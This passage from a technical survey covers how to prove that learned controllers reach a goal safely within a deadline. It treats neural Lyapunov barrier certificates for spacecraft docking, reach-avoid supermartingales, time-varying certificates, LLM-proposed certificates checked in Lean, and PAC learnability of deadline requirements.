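steps, where $m$ is now the largest depth for any region. With $m = 12$, the highest starting speed in the box ($v_0 = 0.4$ m/s) and, for illustration, $\delta = 0.01$, this is 480 steps. But this is only a deadline for the first movement towards the chief, which may be tiny and may be followed by a retreat.

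No docking deadline follows, and neither does eventual docking. Leaving the orbital equations aside, imagine a deputy that alternates between two conditions:

| Condition | Distance $d$ | Speed $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Far and slow | 10 m | 0.1 m/s |
| Near and fast | 9 m | 0.2 m/s |

Moving from far to near lowers the distance, and moving back lowers the speed. The property therefore holds at depth 1 with $\delta = 0.05$, yet the deputy never gets closer than 9 m. This can happen because the property, unlike a variant, allows either quantity to rise while the other falls.

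Mandal and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not establish docking. For future work, they propose a second property, which requires that whenever the deputy's next step takes it closer, its distance is at least $\delta$ lower at some later point. As they formalise it, this property would not establish docking either, because the alternating deputy satisfies it. The deputy moves from 10 m to 9 m, as required, and the property does not apply at 9 m because the next step takes the deputy away. The proof would work if the deputy also had to be approaching again at that later point, and if that point had to come within a fixed number of steps, because each approach would then begin closer than the last.

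The invariant also has a gap. The solver checked only states inside the box, while the proposition assumes the property holds in every state. The proof doesn't show that the deputy stays inside the box, and a burst of thrust could take its velocity above 0.2 m/s. Simulations from random starting points agreed with the property, but they can't close this gap.

The companion paper on certificates describes where stronger properties failed. When Mandal and colleagues tried to prove that the distance decreases, counterexamples clustered in a cone-shaped region where the deputy is much closer to the chief along one axis than along the other. There the deputy needs elaborate manoeuvres to dock, often following spiral paths for which a simple measure of progress is hard to find. The two papers are consistent, since the solver could prove the weaker property, which allows either distance or speed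 to fall, but not the stronger one, which would have implied docking.

The researchers also tried dividing the state space into cells and drawing an arrow from one cell to another whenever some state in the first could lead to some state in the second. If this graph had no cycles and no exits, its longest path would have given a deadline. But a path through the graph can enter a cell at one state and leave it from another, which no real run can do. The graph therefore contained cycles even where the controller works, and smaller cells did not remove them.

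### Neural Lyapunov barrier certificates

The alternative that worked was to train a second network to serve as the certificate. A *neural Lyapunov barrier certificate* is a network $V$ that assigns a number to every state. For some $\alpha > \beta$ and $\delta > 0$, it has to satisfy three conditions, where $s'$ is the next state under the policy:

1. $V(s) \le \beta$ in every starting state.
2. If $V(s) \le \beta$ and $s$ is not a goal state, then $V(s) - V(s') \ge \delta$.
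3. $V(s) \ge \alpha$ in every unsafe state.

This is the variant rule with the set of states where $V \le \beta$ as the invariant. Condition 3 keeps unsafe states out of that set. $V$ also needs a lower bound, $V_{\min}$, which replaces zero in the rule.

Each condition concerns at most one step, so the queries stay the same size however long docking takes. The hardest query, for condition 2, contains one copy of the policy and two of the certificate, one for $s$ and one for $s'$. With 40 ReLUs in the policy and 60 in the certificate, this query has 160 ReLUs, whereas unrolling the policy for fifty steps would give 2,000.

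### Training, counterexample, retraining

Mandal and colleagues first train the controller by ordinary reinforcement learning. This alone was not enough for safety. One network with 32 neurons in each of two layers docked in all 4,000 simulated trials but kept to the speed limit, roughly 0.2 m/s near the chief, in only 5% of them. The researchers then train controller and certificate together in a loop:

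1. Train both networks until the conditions hold, with a small margin, at every sampled state.
2. Have Marabou search the whole state space for a violation.
3. If it finds one, add states near it to the samples and train again.
4. If it finds none, stop, because the certificate is proved.

Even with this loop, plain certificates rarely worked. One improvement, which the paper calls filtering, sets $V$ by hand to $-10$ in goal states and 1.2 in unsafe ones. Condition 3 then holds automatically, and the network has to learn only the other states. The other improvement splits the journey into stages. One controller handles starts near the chief, and the next handles starts farther out and only has to bring the deputy into the region that the earlier certificate covers.

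Each task had five trials with a limit of 12 hours. The deputy started at rest in a square centred on the chief, and the proofs covered docking and the speed limit.

| Farthest start along each axis | Plain certificate | Filtered | Filtered, in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | not tried |
| 2 m | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | not tried |
| 3 m | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 5 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
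| 11 m | not tried | not tried | 5 of 5 |

The 11 m result took 5.7 hours across all five stages in the fastest trial. The original benchmark starts the deputy up to 150 m away, so the proofs cover only the last part of the approach.

A single counterexample gives the training process little information. *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) therefore also measures how far a network is from meeting its requirement. If the network's output should stay above 0, the solver might first prove only that it stays above −5. Training then continues with penalties proportional to the size of each violation, and a later check might prove that the output stays above −2. Searching for the smallest provable $k$ would measure progress towards a deadline in the same way. The paper's example script for "eventually" would need a change,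 however, because it ignores runs whose last state repeats an earlier one and would therefore miss a robot that waits in the same cell forever.

### How many steps the certificate allows

Because $V$ starts at or below $\beta$ and falls by at least $\delta$ per step, the variant rule gives a deadline of

$$\frac{\beta - V_{\min}}{\delta}$$

steps. This bound appears inside a proof in the appendix to Mandal and colleagues' paper, which otherwise presents the result as eventual docking. Filtering adds at most one step, because the filtered check does not require a decrease on the step into the goal.

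The docking experiments used $\beta = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-7}$. Since $V$ is −10 in the goal, $V_{\min}$ is at most −10, and the formula gives at least

$$\frac{1 - (-10)}{10^{-7}} = 110 \text{ million steps}.$$

Using the lowest value outside the goal could improve this bound, but even if $V$ stayed between 0 and 1 there, the bound would be about 10 million. The bound for a journey in several stages is the sum of the bounds for its stages. The certificate therefore proves a deadline, but it is far too late to be useful for a manoeuvre that takes 50 to 60 steps on average.

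A better bound might be possible without retraining. The training objective targets a decrease in $V$ of at least $10^{-4}$ per step at the sampled states, a thousand times the decrease the solver was used to prove. If the solver could confirm that larger decrease everywhere, the bound would fall from 110 million steps to 110,000. Proving a deadline of 200 steps over the same range of $V$ would require a decrease of 0.055 per step. Multiplying $V$ by a constant doesn't help, because its range grows along with the decrease. Training would have to make $V$ resemble the number of steps left, which was not tried in these experiments.

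### Certificates proposed by language models

A certificate can also be a formula instead of a network. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose a formula for the certificate and, where the system needs one, a formula for the policy. A program turns the certificate's conditions into separate statements to prove and tests them on sampled states. It then sends them to satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which handle logic combined with arithmetic, or to Lean, a proof assistant whose small trusted core checks every step of a proof. Counterexamples and failed proofs go back to the language model, which can propose up to five candidates.

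One example is a two-dimensional system that starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The language model proposed a policy and the function $W = 1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2$, which is zero on the unit circle. The solvers proved three of the four conditions. The fourth, that $W$ increases wherever it is zero, involves a cosine, and the only suitable solver ran out of time. Lean accepted the language model's third attempt at a proof, which shows that $W$ increases at a rate of at least 0.3 on the circle. The system therefore can't leave the unit disc, which is well away from the forbidden one.

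The language model's mistakes can't make the result unsound, because the model can't change the statement Lean checks, and the program rejects proofs with gaps. On a benchmark of 105 systems, the method proved certificates for 81. A single proposal without feedback worked for 63, SMT solvers alone for 57 and Lean alone for 60. Lean mattered most for systems with terms such as cosines. When Cao and colleagues gave the 81 successful certificates to SMT solvers alone, the solvers proved all 41 for polynomial systems but only 18 of the other 40.

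"Verified" can mean different things. Five earlier methods together verified 19 of the 51 systems they could handle, but only 11 of those certificates passed under the exact conditions. Some earlier checks left out a small area around the origin or accepted answers within a numerical tolerance. LLM2Cert verified 40 of the same 51 systems under the exact conditions.

The benchmark's tasks concern stability, safety, sets the system never leaves, and regions from which it converges to a resting point, and none has a deadline. The stability conditions don't require $V$ to fall by a minimum amount, so they don't bound the number of steps. For a system that moves in steps, proving a deadline would require showing that $V$ falls by at least $\delta$ at each step taken outside the goal. This inequality is of the same general kind as those the method already checks. The policies in LLM2Cert are also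 short formulas, whereas a proof about a trained controller would have to include all the network's weights.

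## Certificates for systems with chance

The certificates in the last section had to decrease at every possible next state. No certificate can meet that condition for a robot whose wheels may slip at any step, like the one in the first section, so no policy can guarantee that the robot arrives by a deadline.

A system with randomness can still have a sure deadline. For example, a robot that moves either one or two cells per step at random certainly covers three cells within three steps. On a finite model, a sure deadline exists only if the agent would still reach its goal when an opponent picked the random outcomes. Otherwise, the best available guarantee is that the agent arrives safely within k steps with at least a stated probability.

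### Four ways to bound the same probability

Remove the wind from the corridor, and suppose that a step succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot in place. From cell 3 the robot needs three successes, and each takes $1/0.9$ attempts on average, so the expected time is $3/0.9 \approx 3.33$ steps. The figure of 0.991 from the first section, for arrival within 5 steps, is the probability that at least three of five attempts succeed:

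$$0.9^5 + 5 \cdot 0.9^4 \cdot 0.1 + 10 \cdot 0.9^3 \cdot 0.1^2 \approx 0.991.$$

Larger systems have too many outcomes to count this way, so we need a certificate. If a non-negative function $V$ falls by at least $\varepsilon$ on average at each step before arrival, the expected arrival time is at most $V(s_0)/\varepsilon$, because the total expected fall can't exceed the starting value. Here $V$ is the cell number, which starts at 3 and falls by 0.9 per step on average, so the bound is $3/0.9$, which is also the exact expected arrival time.

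We can turn this average into a probability bound with Markov's inequality: a non-negative random quantity with mean $m$ is at least $a$ with probability at most $m/a$. Missing a deadline of 5 steps means taking at least 6, so the probability of missing it is at most $3.33/6 \approx 0.56$. This proves only that the agent arrives within 5 steps with probability at least 44%. Proving 99% this way would require extending the deadline to 333 steps.

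The bound is poor because a robot with the same average could be late much more often than this one. We can improve it by using the fact that the robot needs at least three steps. We apply the inequality to the number of steps beyond three, which has a mean of 0.33. The robot is late only if it takes at least three extra steps, so it arrives on time with probability at least 89%.

A different certificate does better still. Let $W = 9^c$ in cell $c$. After one step its expected value is

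$$0.9 \cdot 9^{c-1} + 0.1 \cdot 9^c = 0.2 \cdot 9^c,$$

so $W$ shrinks to a fifth on average. It starts at $9^3 = 729$. Counting runs that have arrived as 0, its expected value after five steps is at most $729 \cdot 0.2^5 \approx 0.233$. Every run that has not arrived has $W \ge 9$, so such runs have probability at most $0.233/9 \approx 0.026$.

| Argument | Proved probability of arrival within 5 steps |
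|---|---|
| Expected decrease and Markov's inequality | 44.4% |
| The same, using the three-step minimum | 88.9% |
| Expected decrease by a constant factor | 97.4% |
| Exact calculation | 99.1% |

### Reach-avoid supermartingales

This corridor has no danger in it. Most tasks do, and then the certificate has to bound the chance of an accident as well. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced a certificate for both, the *reach-avoid supermartingale*. For a target probability $p < 1$, it is a continuous function $V$ such that:

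1. $V(s) \ge 0$ in every state.
2. $V(s) \le 1$ in every starting state.
3. $V(s) \ge \frac{1}{1-p}$ in every unsafe state.
4. For some $\varepsilon > 0$, the expected next value $\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ is at most $V(s) - \varepsilon$ in every state $s$ outside the goal with $V(s) \le \frac{1}{1-p}$.

The agent then reaches the goal, without first entering an unsafe state, with probability at least $p$.

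Conditions 2 and 3 bound the probability of an accident. For $p = 0.9$, $V$ has to grow at least tenfold before an accident can happen, and a non-negative quantity that never rises on average has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever growing tenfold. In the deterministic case, the states with low $V$ formed an invariant. Noise can push the agent out of any such set, so the guarantee relies instead on the ratio between the two levels of $V$.

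Condition 1 matters because large negative values could offset the high value of an unsafe state in the average. Suppose that from a start with $V = 1$, the agent enters an unsafe state with $V = 10$ half the time and a state with $V = -10$ the other half. $V$ falls from 1 to 0 on average, even though the agent has an accident in half its runs.

Without the $\varepsilon$ in condition 4, a robot with its motor switched off would satisfy the conditions. $V$ could be 1 wherever the robot starts and would never rise, but the robot would never reach its goal. The condition doesn't apply above the level $\frac{1}{1-p}$ because the proof already counts a run as a failure once $V$ reaches that level, so there is no need to show progress from states such as the bottom of the stairwell.

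The level would be infinite for $p = 1$, so the method can't prove safety with probability 1 when there are unsafe states. If there are none, condition 3 no longer applies and the certificate becomes a *ranking supermartingale*, which proves that the agent reaches its goal with probability 1. In *Neural Control with Certificates for Safe Autonomy*, Zikelic (2025) traces ranking supermartingales to work by Kushner in 1966 and by Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan in 2013. The safety part of the certificate comes from the stochastic barrier functions that Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas proposed in 2004.

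Suppose a failed step now slides the robot one cell towards the stairwell in cell 6. Take $V = 3^{c-3}$, which is 1 in cell 3 and 27 in the stairwell. Each step multiplies the expected value of $V$ by $0.9/3 + 0.1 \cdot 3 = 0.6$. The expected decrease is smallest in cell 1, where it is $0.4 \cdot \tfrac19 \approx 0.044$. For $p = 0.96$ the level is 25, which is below 27, so all four conditions hold. The robot therefore reaches the goal safely with probability at least 96%, and the true probability is 99.86%.

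This guarantee has no deadline. Suppose the motor responds to only one command in a thousand and the robot otherwise stays put. The same $V$ satisfies every condition with $\varepsilon$ a thousand times smaller, and the proved probability is still 96%, but the robot takes a thousand times as long.

### Deriving a deadline from the certificate

The size of $\varepsilon$ limits the time. The following bound follows from the four conditions, but the paper does not state it as a theorem. Let $T$ be the first step at which the run is in the goal or $V$ has reached $\frac{1}{1-p}$.

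First, $V$ falls by at least $\varepsilon$ on average at each step before $T$ and can't go below 0, so $\mathbb{E}[T] \le V(s_0)/\varepsilon$. The appendix of Žikelić and colleagues contains this step, although its last line omits the division by $\varepsilon$. Their theorem is unaffected because it only needs the expected time to be finite. Second, Markov's inequality gives

$$\Pr(T > k) \le \frac{V(s_0)}{\varepsilon (k+1)}.$$

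Third, a run that has not arrived safely by step k either reached the level $\frac{1}{1-p}$, which has probability at most $1-p$, or is still between the two at step k. Adding the probabilities of these failures gives

$$\Pr(\text{safe arrival within } k) \;\ge\; p - \frac{V(s_0)}{\varepsilon(k+1)}.$$

For the sliding robot, the bound is $0.96 - 22.5/(k+1)$. It gives no guarantee for deadlines below 23 steps and reaches 90% only at 374 steps. The function $V = c/3$ falls faster near the goal, with $\varepsilon \approx 0.267$, and gives the bound $0.49 - 3.75/(k+1)$. This bound is better for short deadlines but cannot exceed 49%, because $V$ only doubles between cell 3 and the stairwell.

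The exponential function can bound the chance of an accident while the linear one bounds the time. Together they show that the agent reaches its goal within $k$ steps with probability at least $0.96 - 3.75/(k+1)$, which is 78% for 20 steps and 90% for 62. The exact probability for 20 steps is 99.86%, so even the combined bound is far from tight.

Simply adding the two failure probabilities is also somewhat wasteful, because both draw on the same starting value. Adding up the expected falls over the first $k+1$ steps shows that

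$$\frac{\Pr(\text{level reached by } k)}{1-p} + \varepsilon(k+1)\Pr(T > k) \le V(s_0) \le 1.$$

Once $\varepsilon(k+1)$ is at least $\frac{1}{1-p}$, the two probabilities together are at most $1-p$. The full 96% guarantee therefore also holds with a deadline, which is 562 steps for the exponential function.

Newer results still mostly don't bound the time to reach the goal. *Reach-Avoid Certificates for Contact-based Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2026) covers systems that combine continuous motion with resets at each contact. Its certificate proves safe arrival with probability at least $1 - V(s_0)/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the failure level. One lemma shows that the expected time until the run succeeds or fails is finite, but the main theorem has an infinite horizon. Other work, such as *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses such probability bounds only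 to guide training.

### Checking an average at infinitely many states

We could check condition 4 in the corridor one cell at a time, but a robot with a position and a velocity has infinitely many states. When $V$ and the policy are both neural networks, there is also usually no formula for the expected next value of $V$.

Žikelić and colleagues check the condition on a grid and add a safety margin for the points in between. They divide the noise into small intervals, bound $V$ on each, and weight the bounds by probability. This gives an upper bound on the expected next value at each grid point. The margin comes from *Lipschitz constants*, which limit how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. If every state is within $\tau$ of a grid point, it is enough to show at the grid points that

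$$\mathbb{E}[V(s')] < V(s) - \tau K, \qquad K = L_V\,(L_f(L_\pi + 1) + 1),$$

where $L_V$, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ are the constants for the certificate, the dynamics and the policy. With $L_V = 2$, $L_f = 1$ and $L_\pi = 3$, for instance, $K$ is 10, so a grid with $\tau = 0.001$ needs a margin of 0.01.

The provable $\varepsilon$ is the decrease left after subtracting this margin, so a coarse grid gives a later deadline even if the policy reaches the goal quickly. The check also gives a usable value of $\varepsilon$, the smallest remaining decrease over all relevant grid points, but the paper reports only the probabilities.

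The networks had two hidden layers of 128 neurons. Training alternated with checking in the same kind of counterexample loop as for the docking spacecraft, and each run was limited to three hours. A simpler method first trained a certificate for arrival alone, then calculated how much safety that certificate implied.

| Task | Arrival first, safety afterwards | Reach-avoid supermartingale |
|---|---|---|
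| Two-dimensional system | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Collision avoidance | failed | 90.4% |

These are the highest probabilities each method could prove. The gap on the pendulum is large because training a function only for arrival does not require it to be high in the unsafe region.

A second experiment started from policies that had received only a fifth of the usual initial training. With the policy fixed, the method failed to find a certificate for any of the three tasks. When it could also adjust the policy, it proved 96.7% for the two-dimensional system and 80.9% for collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum. Failing to find a certificate doesn't show that the policy is bad, since the search may have missed a valid one.

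All three tasks have only two state variables because the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points along each axis, two variables need 10,000 points and five need 10 billion. Training penalises large Lipschitz constants so that a coarser grid is enough, but the grid still becomes too large as variables are added, and Zikelic lists scalability among the open challenges. The proof also covers only the dynamics and noise in the model, so a change in either requires a new check.

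### Building the deadline into the certificate

Markov's inequality loses so much because it works from a single average. On a finite system we can avoid it by computing the probabilities backward from the deadline. Let $P_i(s)$ be the probability of arriving safely from $s$ with $i$ steps left. It is 1 in the goal and 0 in unsafe states, and $P_0(s) = 0$ everywhere else. For the other states,

$$P_i(s) = \mathbb{E}[P_{i-1}(s')].$$

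For the first version of the slippery corridor, where a failed step leaves the robot in place, five rounds give the exact answer.

| Steps left | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.972 | 0.729 |
| 4 | 0.9999 | 0.9963 | 0.9477 |
| 5 | 0.99999 | 0.9995 | 0.9914 |

If the agent can choose between actions, taking the best one in each entry also produces the best policy, which may depend on the time left. For example, the robot from the first section had a 5-step ramp that works 90% of the time and a 12-step route that always works. It should take the long route with 12 steps left and the ramp with 11.

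Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, carry this recursion over to continuous states. Their certificate $R(s, i)$ depends on the number of steps left and has to stay below the true probability, apart from some slack. For a deadline of $H$ steps, it needs non-negative constants $\alpha_i$, $\beta_i$ and $\gamma$ such that:

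1. $R(s,i) \ge 0$ in every state.
2. $R(s,i) \le 1 + \alpha_i$ in the goal.
3. $R(s,i) \le \alpha_i$ in unsafe states.
4. $R(s,0) \le \alpha_0$ in safe states outside the goal.
5. $R(s,i) \le \mathbb{E}[R(s',i-1)] - \alpha_{i-1} + \alpha_i + \beta_i$ in those same states, for $i \ge 1$.
6. $R(s,H) \ge \gamma$ in starting states.

Safe arrival within $H$ steps then has probability at least

$$\gamma - \alpha_H - \sum_{i=1}^{H}\beta_i.$$

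With the slack set to zero, the corridor table satisfies these conditions and gives the exact 99.1%. Continuous systems need the slack because the true probability drops abruptly at the edges of regions, while $R$ has to be continuous. The constants $\alpha_i$ allow for that mismatch, and $\beta_i$ allows $R$ to violate the recursion slightly at step $i$, but both reduce the proved probability.

The method searches for $R$ among polynomials and turns each of the six conditions into a requirement that some polynomial be a sum of squares. Such a polynomial can't be negative, and a solver can look for the sums by convex optimisation, where every local optimum is global. The dynamics and the controller must then also be polynomials, so a trained neural network would first need a polynomial approximation with a bounded error.

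For a deadline of 50 steps, the time-varying version proved a bound of 78% with polynomials of degree 6, compared with 35% for an earlier finite-horizon certificate. The earlier method proved 61% with degree 18. Other tests used existing controllers and compared the bounds with simulations.

| System | Deadline | Degree | Proved probability | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional contraction | 10 steps | 16 | 94% | 72 s |
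| Three-dimensional aircraft | 10 steps | 6 | 55% | 59 s |
| Three-dimensional aircraft | 20 steps | 6 | 82% | 263 s |
| Three-dimensional aircraft | 30 steps | 6 | 99% | 1,124 s |
| Three room temperatures | 10 steps | 6 | 74% | 5,989 s |

In simulation, the contraction succeeded in 96% of runs, the aircraft in 99% and the three-room system in 82%. The contraction's simulations allowed 100 steps, so some of its gap may come from the longer time.

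The method can also design a linear controller together with the certificate. Without control, a second contraction system reached its goal safely in 19% of simulated runs. With the controller, it did so in 95% of runs, and the certificate proved a probability of at least 93% for a deadline of 20 steps. The computation took about 18 minutes.

Using a separate polynomial for every step takes a lot of computation. In the worst case, the computation grows with $(H+1)^3$, which is a factor of 22 when the deadline increases from 10 to 30 steps. The computing time for the aircraft grew by a factor of 19. But keeping the degree low greatly reduces the number of coefficients. In three variables, a polynomial of degree 6 has 84 coefficients and one of degree 24 has 2,925, so 31 polynomials of degree 6 together have fewer coefficients than one of degree 24.

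Mazouz and colleagues also propose a certificate that takes less computation, with one function $R(s)$ for all steps and a bound of $\gamma - \alpha - H\beta$. This version shouldn't count as evidence that an agent meets a deadline, because its conditions include no counterpart to condition 4, which sets the probability to zero at the deadline. A robot that never leaves cell 3 satisfies them with $R = 1$ in every safe cell, $R = 0$ in the stairwell and no slack, and the formula then gives it a 100% chance of arriving by any deadline. The paper treats the reach-avoid supermartingale as a special case, with $R = 1 - (1-p)V$, but the supermartingale requires a strict expected decrease that excludes this robot. If noise is certain to eventually drive every run into the goal or an unsafe state, the single function still bounds the chance of eventual safe arrival, but not the chance of arriving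 by the deadline.

### Training controller and certificate together in continuous time

Real vehicles move in continuous time, so a proof about a discretised model may not apply to them. In *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025) give examples where the discrete and continuous models change at different rates. Without noise, a quantity $x$ that shrinks at the rate $x/2$ decays as $e^{-0.5t}$ in continuous time, whereas a discrete model that updates once per unit of time halves it at each step. The discrete model therefore falls from 8 to 1 in 3 units of time, while the continuous one takes about 4.2 and would miss a deadline of 3.

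This certificate applies to stochastic differential equations, in which noise acts continuously. Instead of an expected decrease per step, it uses the *generator* of $V$, which is the expected rate of change of $V$, including a term for the noise. It also bounds the probability that the system stays in the goal region after reaching it. The certificate is checked after training, with the policy fixed.

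*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) moves the check into training. The algorithm divides the state space into cells and bounds how badly the certificate could violate each condition anywhere in a cell. The training loss is the weighted sum of these worst-case violations. A loss of zero proves that every condition holds in every state, without a separate verification step. The bounds are differentiable, so training can adjust the controller at the same time to make it easier to certify. The algorithm also splits the cells with the largest violations and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the conditions by a wide margin.

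The certificate has to be at most 1 at the start, at least $\beta$ in unsafe states, and have a negative generator in between. It then proves safe arrival with probability at least $1 - 1/\beta$, again without a time limit. The training loss, however, asks for the generator to be at most $-\varepsilon$ for a small fixed $\varepsilon$. The earlier derivation therefore carries over, and gives safe arrival by time $t$ with probability at least

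$$1 - \frac{1}{\beta} - \frac{V(s_0)}{\varepsilon t}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ were 0.001 and $1/\beta$ were 0.05, with $V(s_0) = 1$, this would prove a probability of 90% only for $t \geq 20{,}000$. As with the docking certificate, training would have to produce a larger decrease to make the deadline useful.

For a given controller, the method proved a 95% chance of safe arrival in versions of geometric Brownian motion with up to five state variables. In these systems, the noise grows with the state.

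| State variables | Cells | Time | Cells used by the method of Neustroev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 s | 92,911 |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 min | out of memory at 434,186 |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 min | not tried |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 h | not tried |

On an inverted pendulum, however, the new method took 423 seconds, compared with 129 for the older one, even though it used fewer cells.

Joint training of controller and certificate worked on systems with up to three state variables. It succeeded on all four systems tried, again with a proved probability of 95%. A noisy version of the chaotic Lorenz system took about 4 hours. A model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft moving from near-hover to forward flight took about 23 hours and required 167,411 cells. Every simulated run of the finished controllers succeeded, so the 95% reflects the threshold Kong and colleagues set more than any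 observed failures.

For larger systems, the method checks the conditions at random states instead of cell by cell, and adjusts only the certificate's last layer. It handled ten state variables in about 94 seconds with a million samples. With confidence $1 - 10^{-9}$, the conditions can fail only in a set with a probability of at most 0.00013 under the sampling distribution. But a run may enter that set and stay there, like the corridor robot that waits forever in cell 2. The stated chance of safe arrival follows only if the conditions hold in that set too.

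## What learning from samples can promise about a deadline

A certificate or a solved game needs a model of the environment. An agent without a model can only act and record what happens, so it never knows the transition probabilities exactly, and any guarantee has to allow for unlucky samples.

### Probably approximately correct learning

The usual guarantee of this kind is *probably approximately correct*, or PAC. The user picks a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. After $N$ sampled transitions, the algorithm has to output a policy $\pi$ such that

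$$\Pr\left(V^\pi \ge V^* - \varepsilon\right) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $V^\pi$ is the probability that a run of $\pi$ satisfies the formula, and $V^*$ is the highest probability any policy can achieve. Yang and colleagues also require $N$ to be polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions. The user can then calculate the amount of training in advance, without knowing anything else about the environment.

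The guarantee contains two probabilities. Suppose $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$ and the best policy docks on time in 99% of runs. Training then has at least a 95% chance of producing a policy that docks on time in at least 94% of runs. If the best policy docks on time in only 30% of runs, the guaranteed on-time rate falls to 25%.

Yang and colleagues proved that exactly the finitary formulas are learnable in this sense. No other formula is learnable, even if the algorithm can sample any action in any state without first having to reach that state.

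### Two environments that look the same

The proof uses two environments. In the first, a robot is at a junction with two buttons. Pressing a button usually does nothing, but with probability $p$ the first button sends the robot to the dock and the second drops it into a stairwell for good. The second environment is identical except that the buttons are swapped. In both, the requirement is to reach the dock eventually.

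A robot that keeps pressing the right button docks with probability 1, and one that keeps pressing the wrong button never docks. But until a press has some effect, the two environments produce exactly the same samples. After $N$ presses, the probability that nothing has happened is at least $(1-p)^N$. The learner can then only guess, and any way of guessing fails at least half the time in one of the two environments. To keep the failure probability at or below $\delta$, it needs $\tfrac12(1-p)^N \le \delta$, or

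$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For $\delta = 0.05$, this is 22 presses if $p = 0.1$, 2,302 if $p = 0.001$, and about 2.3 million if $p = 10^{-6}$. The environment has three states and two actions in every case, so no $N$ calculated from those two counts is large enough for every $p$.

Yang and colleagues tested existing learning algorithms on this pair, with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as $p$ fell.

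The same construction works for any formula that isn't finitary. Such a formula always has a trace that repeats some pattern forever, and a continuation that, after any number of repetitions, would change whether the formula is satisfied. For "never the stairs", the pattern is staying in the hall and the continuation is driving onto the stairs. Yang and colleagues label the states of the two environments so that, as before, satisfying the formula depends on finding the right button.

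*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety or reachability requirements. Its definition lets the algorithm output a new policy at every step and limits how many of these policies may be poor. The result holds however fast this limit grows with the size of the problem, even faster than any polynomial. Translating the requirement into discounted rewards and using a PAC algorithm for those doesn't avoid the problem, because no translation that relies only on samples can ensure that a near-optimal policy for the rewards is also near-optimal for the original requirement.

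### Why a deadline makes learning possible

Suppose the robot at the junction now has 40 steps to dock. With the right button, it succeeds with probability $1 - (1-p)^{40}$. If $p$ is below about 0.00128, this is less than 5%, so with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ every policy counts as near-optimal, including one that presses the wrong button. If $p$ is larger, 1,796 presses are enough, because the chance that none has any effect is at most 10%. A coin toss picks the wrong button in half of those cases, so the chance of choosing wrongly is at most $\delta = 0.05$. The same number of presses therefore works for every $p$. A deadline of 400 steps would require 17,957 presses.

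The guarantee means little when $p$ is tiny, since the learned policy is then near-optimal only because every policy almost always misses the deadline.

For finitary formulas in general, Yang and colleagues add the formula's progress to the state and turn the task into collecting reward over a fixed number of steps. They then use the sample bound that Dann and colleagues (2019) proved for such tasks. The definition of "polynomial" allows constants that depend on the formula, so the extra samples needed for a longer deadline can be hidden in them.

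A requirement to stay safe until the goal and reach it within $k$ steps is therefore learnable. Adding "and stay safe forever" makes it unlearnable, because a very unlikely accident may come after any amount of training. "Answer every request within $k$ steps" is also unlearnable, even though each request has a deadline, because the environment may produce difficult requests so rarely that the learner never sees one. Both requirements become learnable if they apply only for a fixed number of steps. For example, "Answer every request made in the first 10,000 steps within 40 steps" is finitary, with a horizon of 10,040 steps.

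### Ways round the theorem

Yang and colleagues sort other algorithms by which part of the PAC guarantee they give up:

- Brázdil and colleagues (2014) require the user to state a minimum for all non-zero transition probabilities. If the robot's owner knows that $p$ is at least 0.001, then 2,302 presses settle the matter.
- Fu and Topcu (2014) give a guarantee that depends on how long the environment takes to reach a steady state, which the user has to know.
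- Ashok and colleagues (2019) let the algorithm run for a set time and return whatever $\varepsilon$ it has achieved. This may be 1, which guarantees nothing.
- Several groups replace the formula with a relaxed version that approaches the original as a parameter approaches its limit. Yang and colleagues conjecture that the relaxed versions are PAC-learnable, but a guarantee for one of them isn't a guarantee for the original formula.

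The first two options require knowledge of the environment that samples can't supply. A thousand presses without effect are equally consistent with a button that never works and one that works once in a million presses. Setting a deadline is often easier to justify, since the owner usually knows how long the robot is allowed to take.

### The fastest route can miss the deadline more often

Even when a deadline is learnable, the usual training objective may reward something else. Suppose a robot has 10 steps to reach its dock and can choose between two corridors. The short one takes 4 steps in 80% of runs, but in the other 20% people block it and the trip takes 16. The long one always takes 9.

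| | Short corridor | Long corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Mean arrival time | 6.4 steps | 9 steps |
| Probability of arriving within 10 steps | 80% | 100% |
| Discounted value, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Discounted value, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 0.94 | 0.91 |

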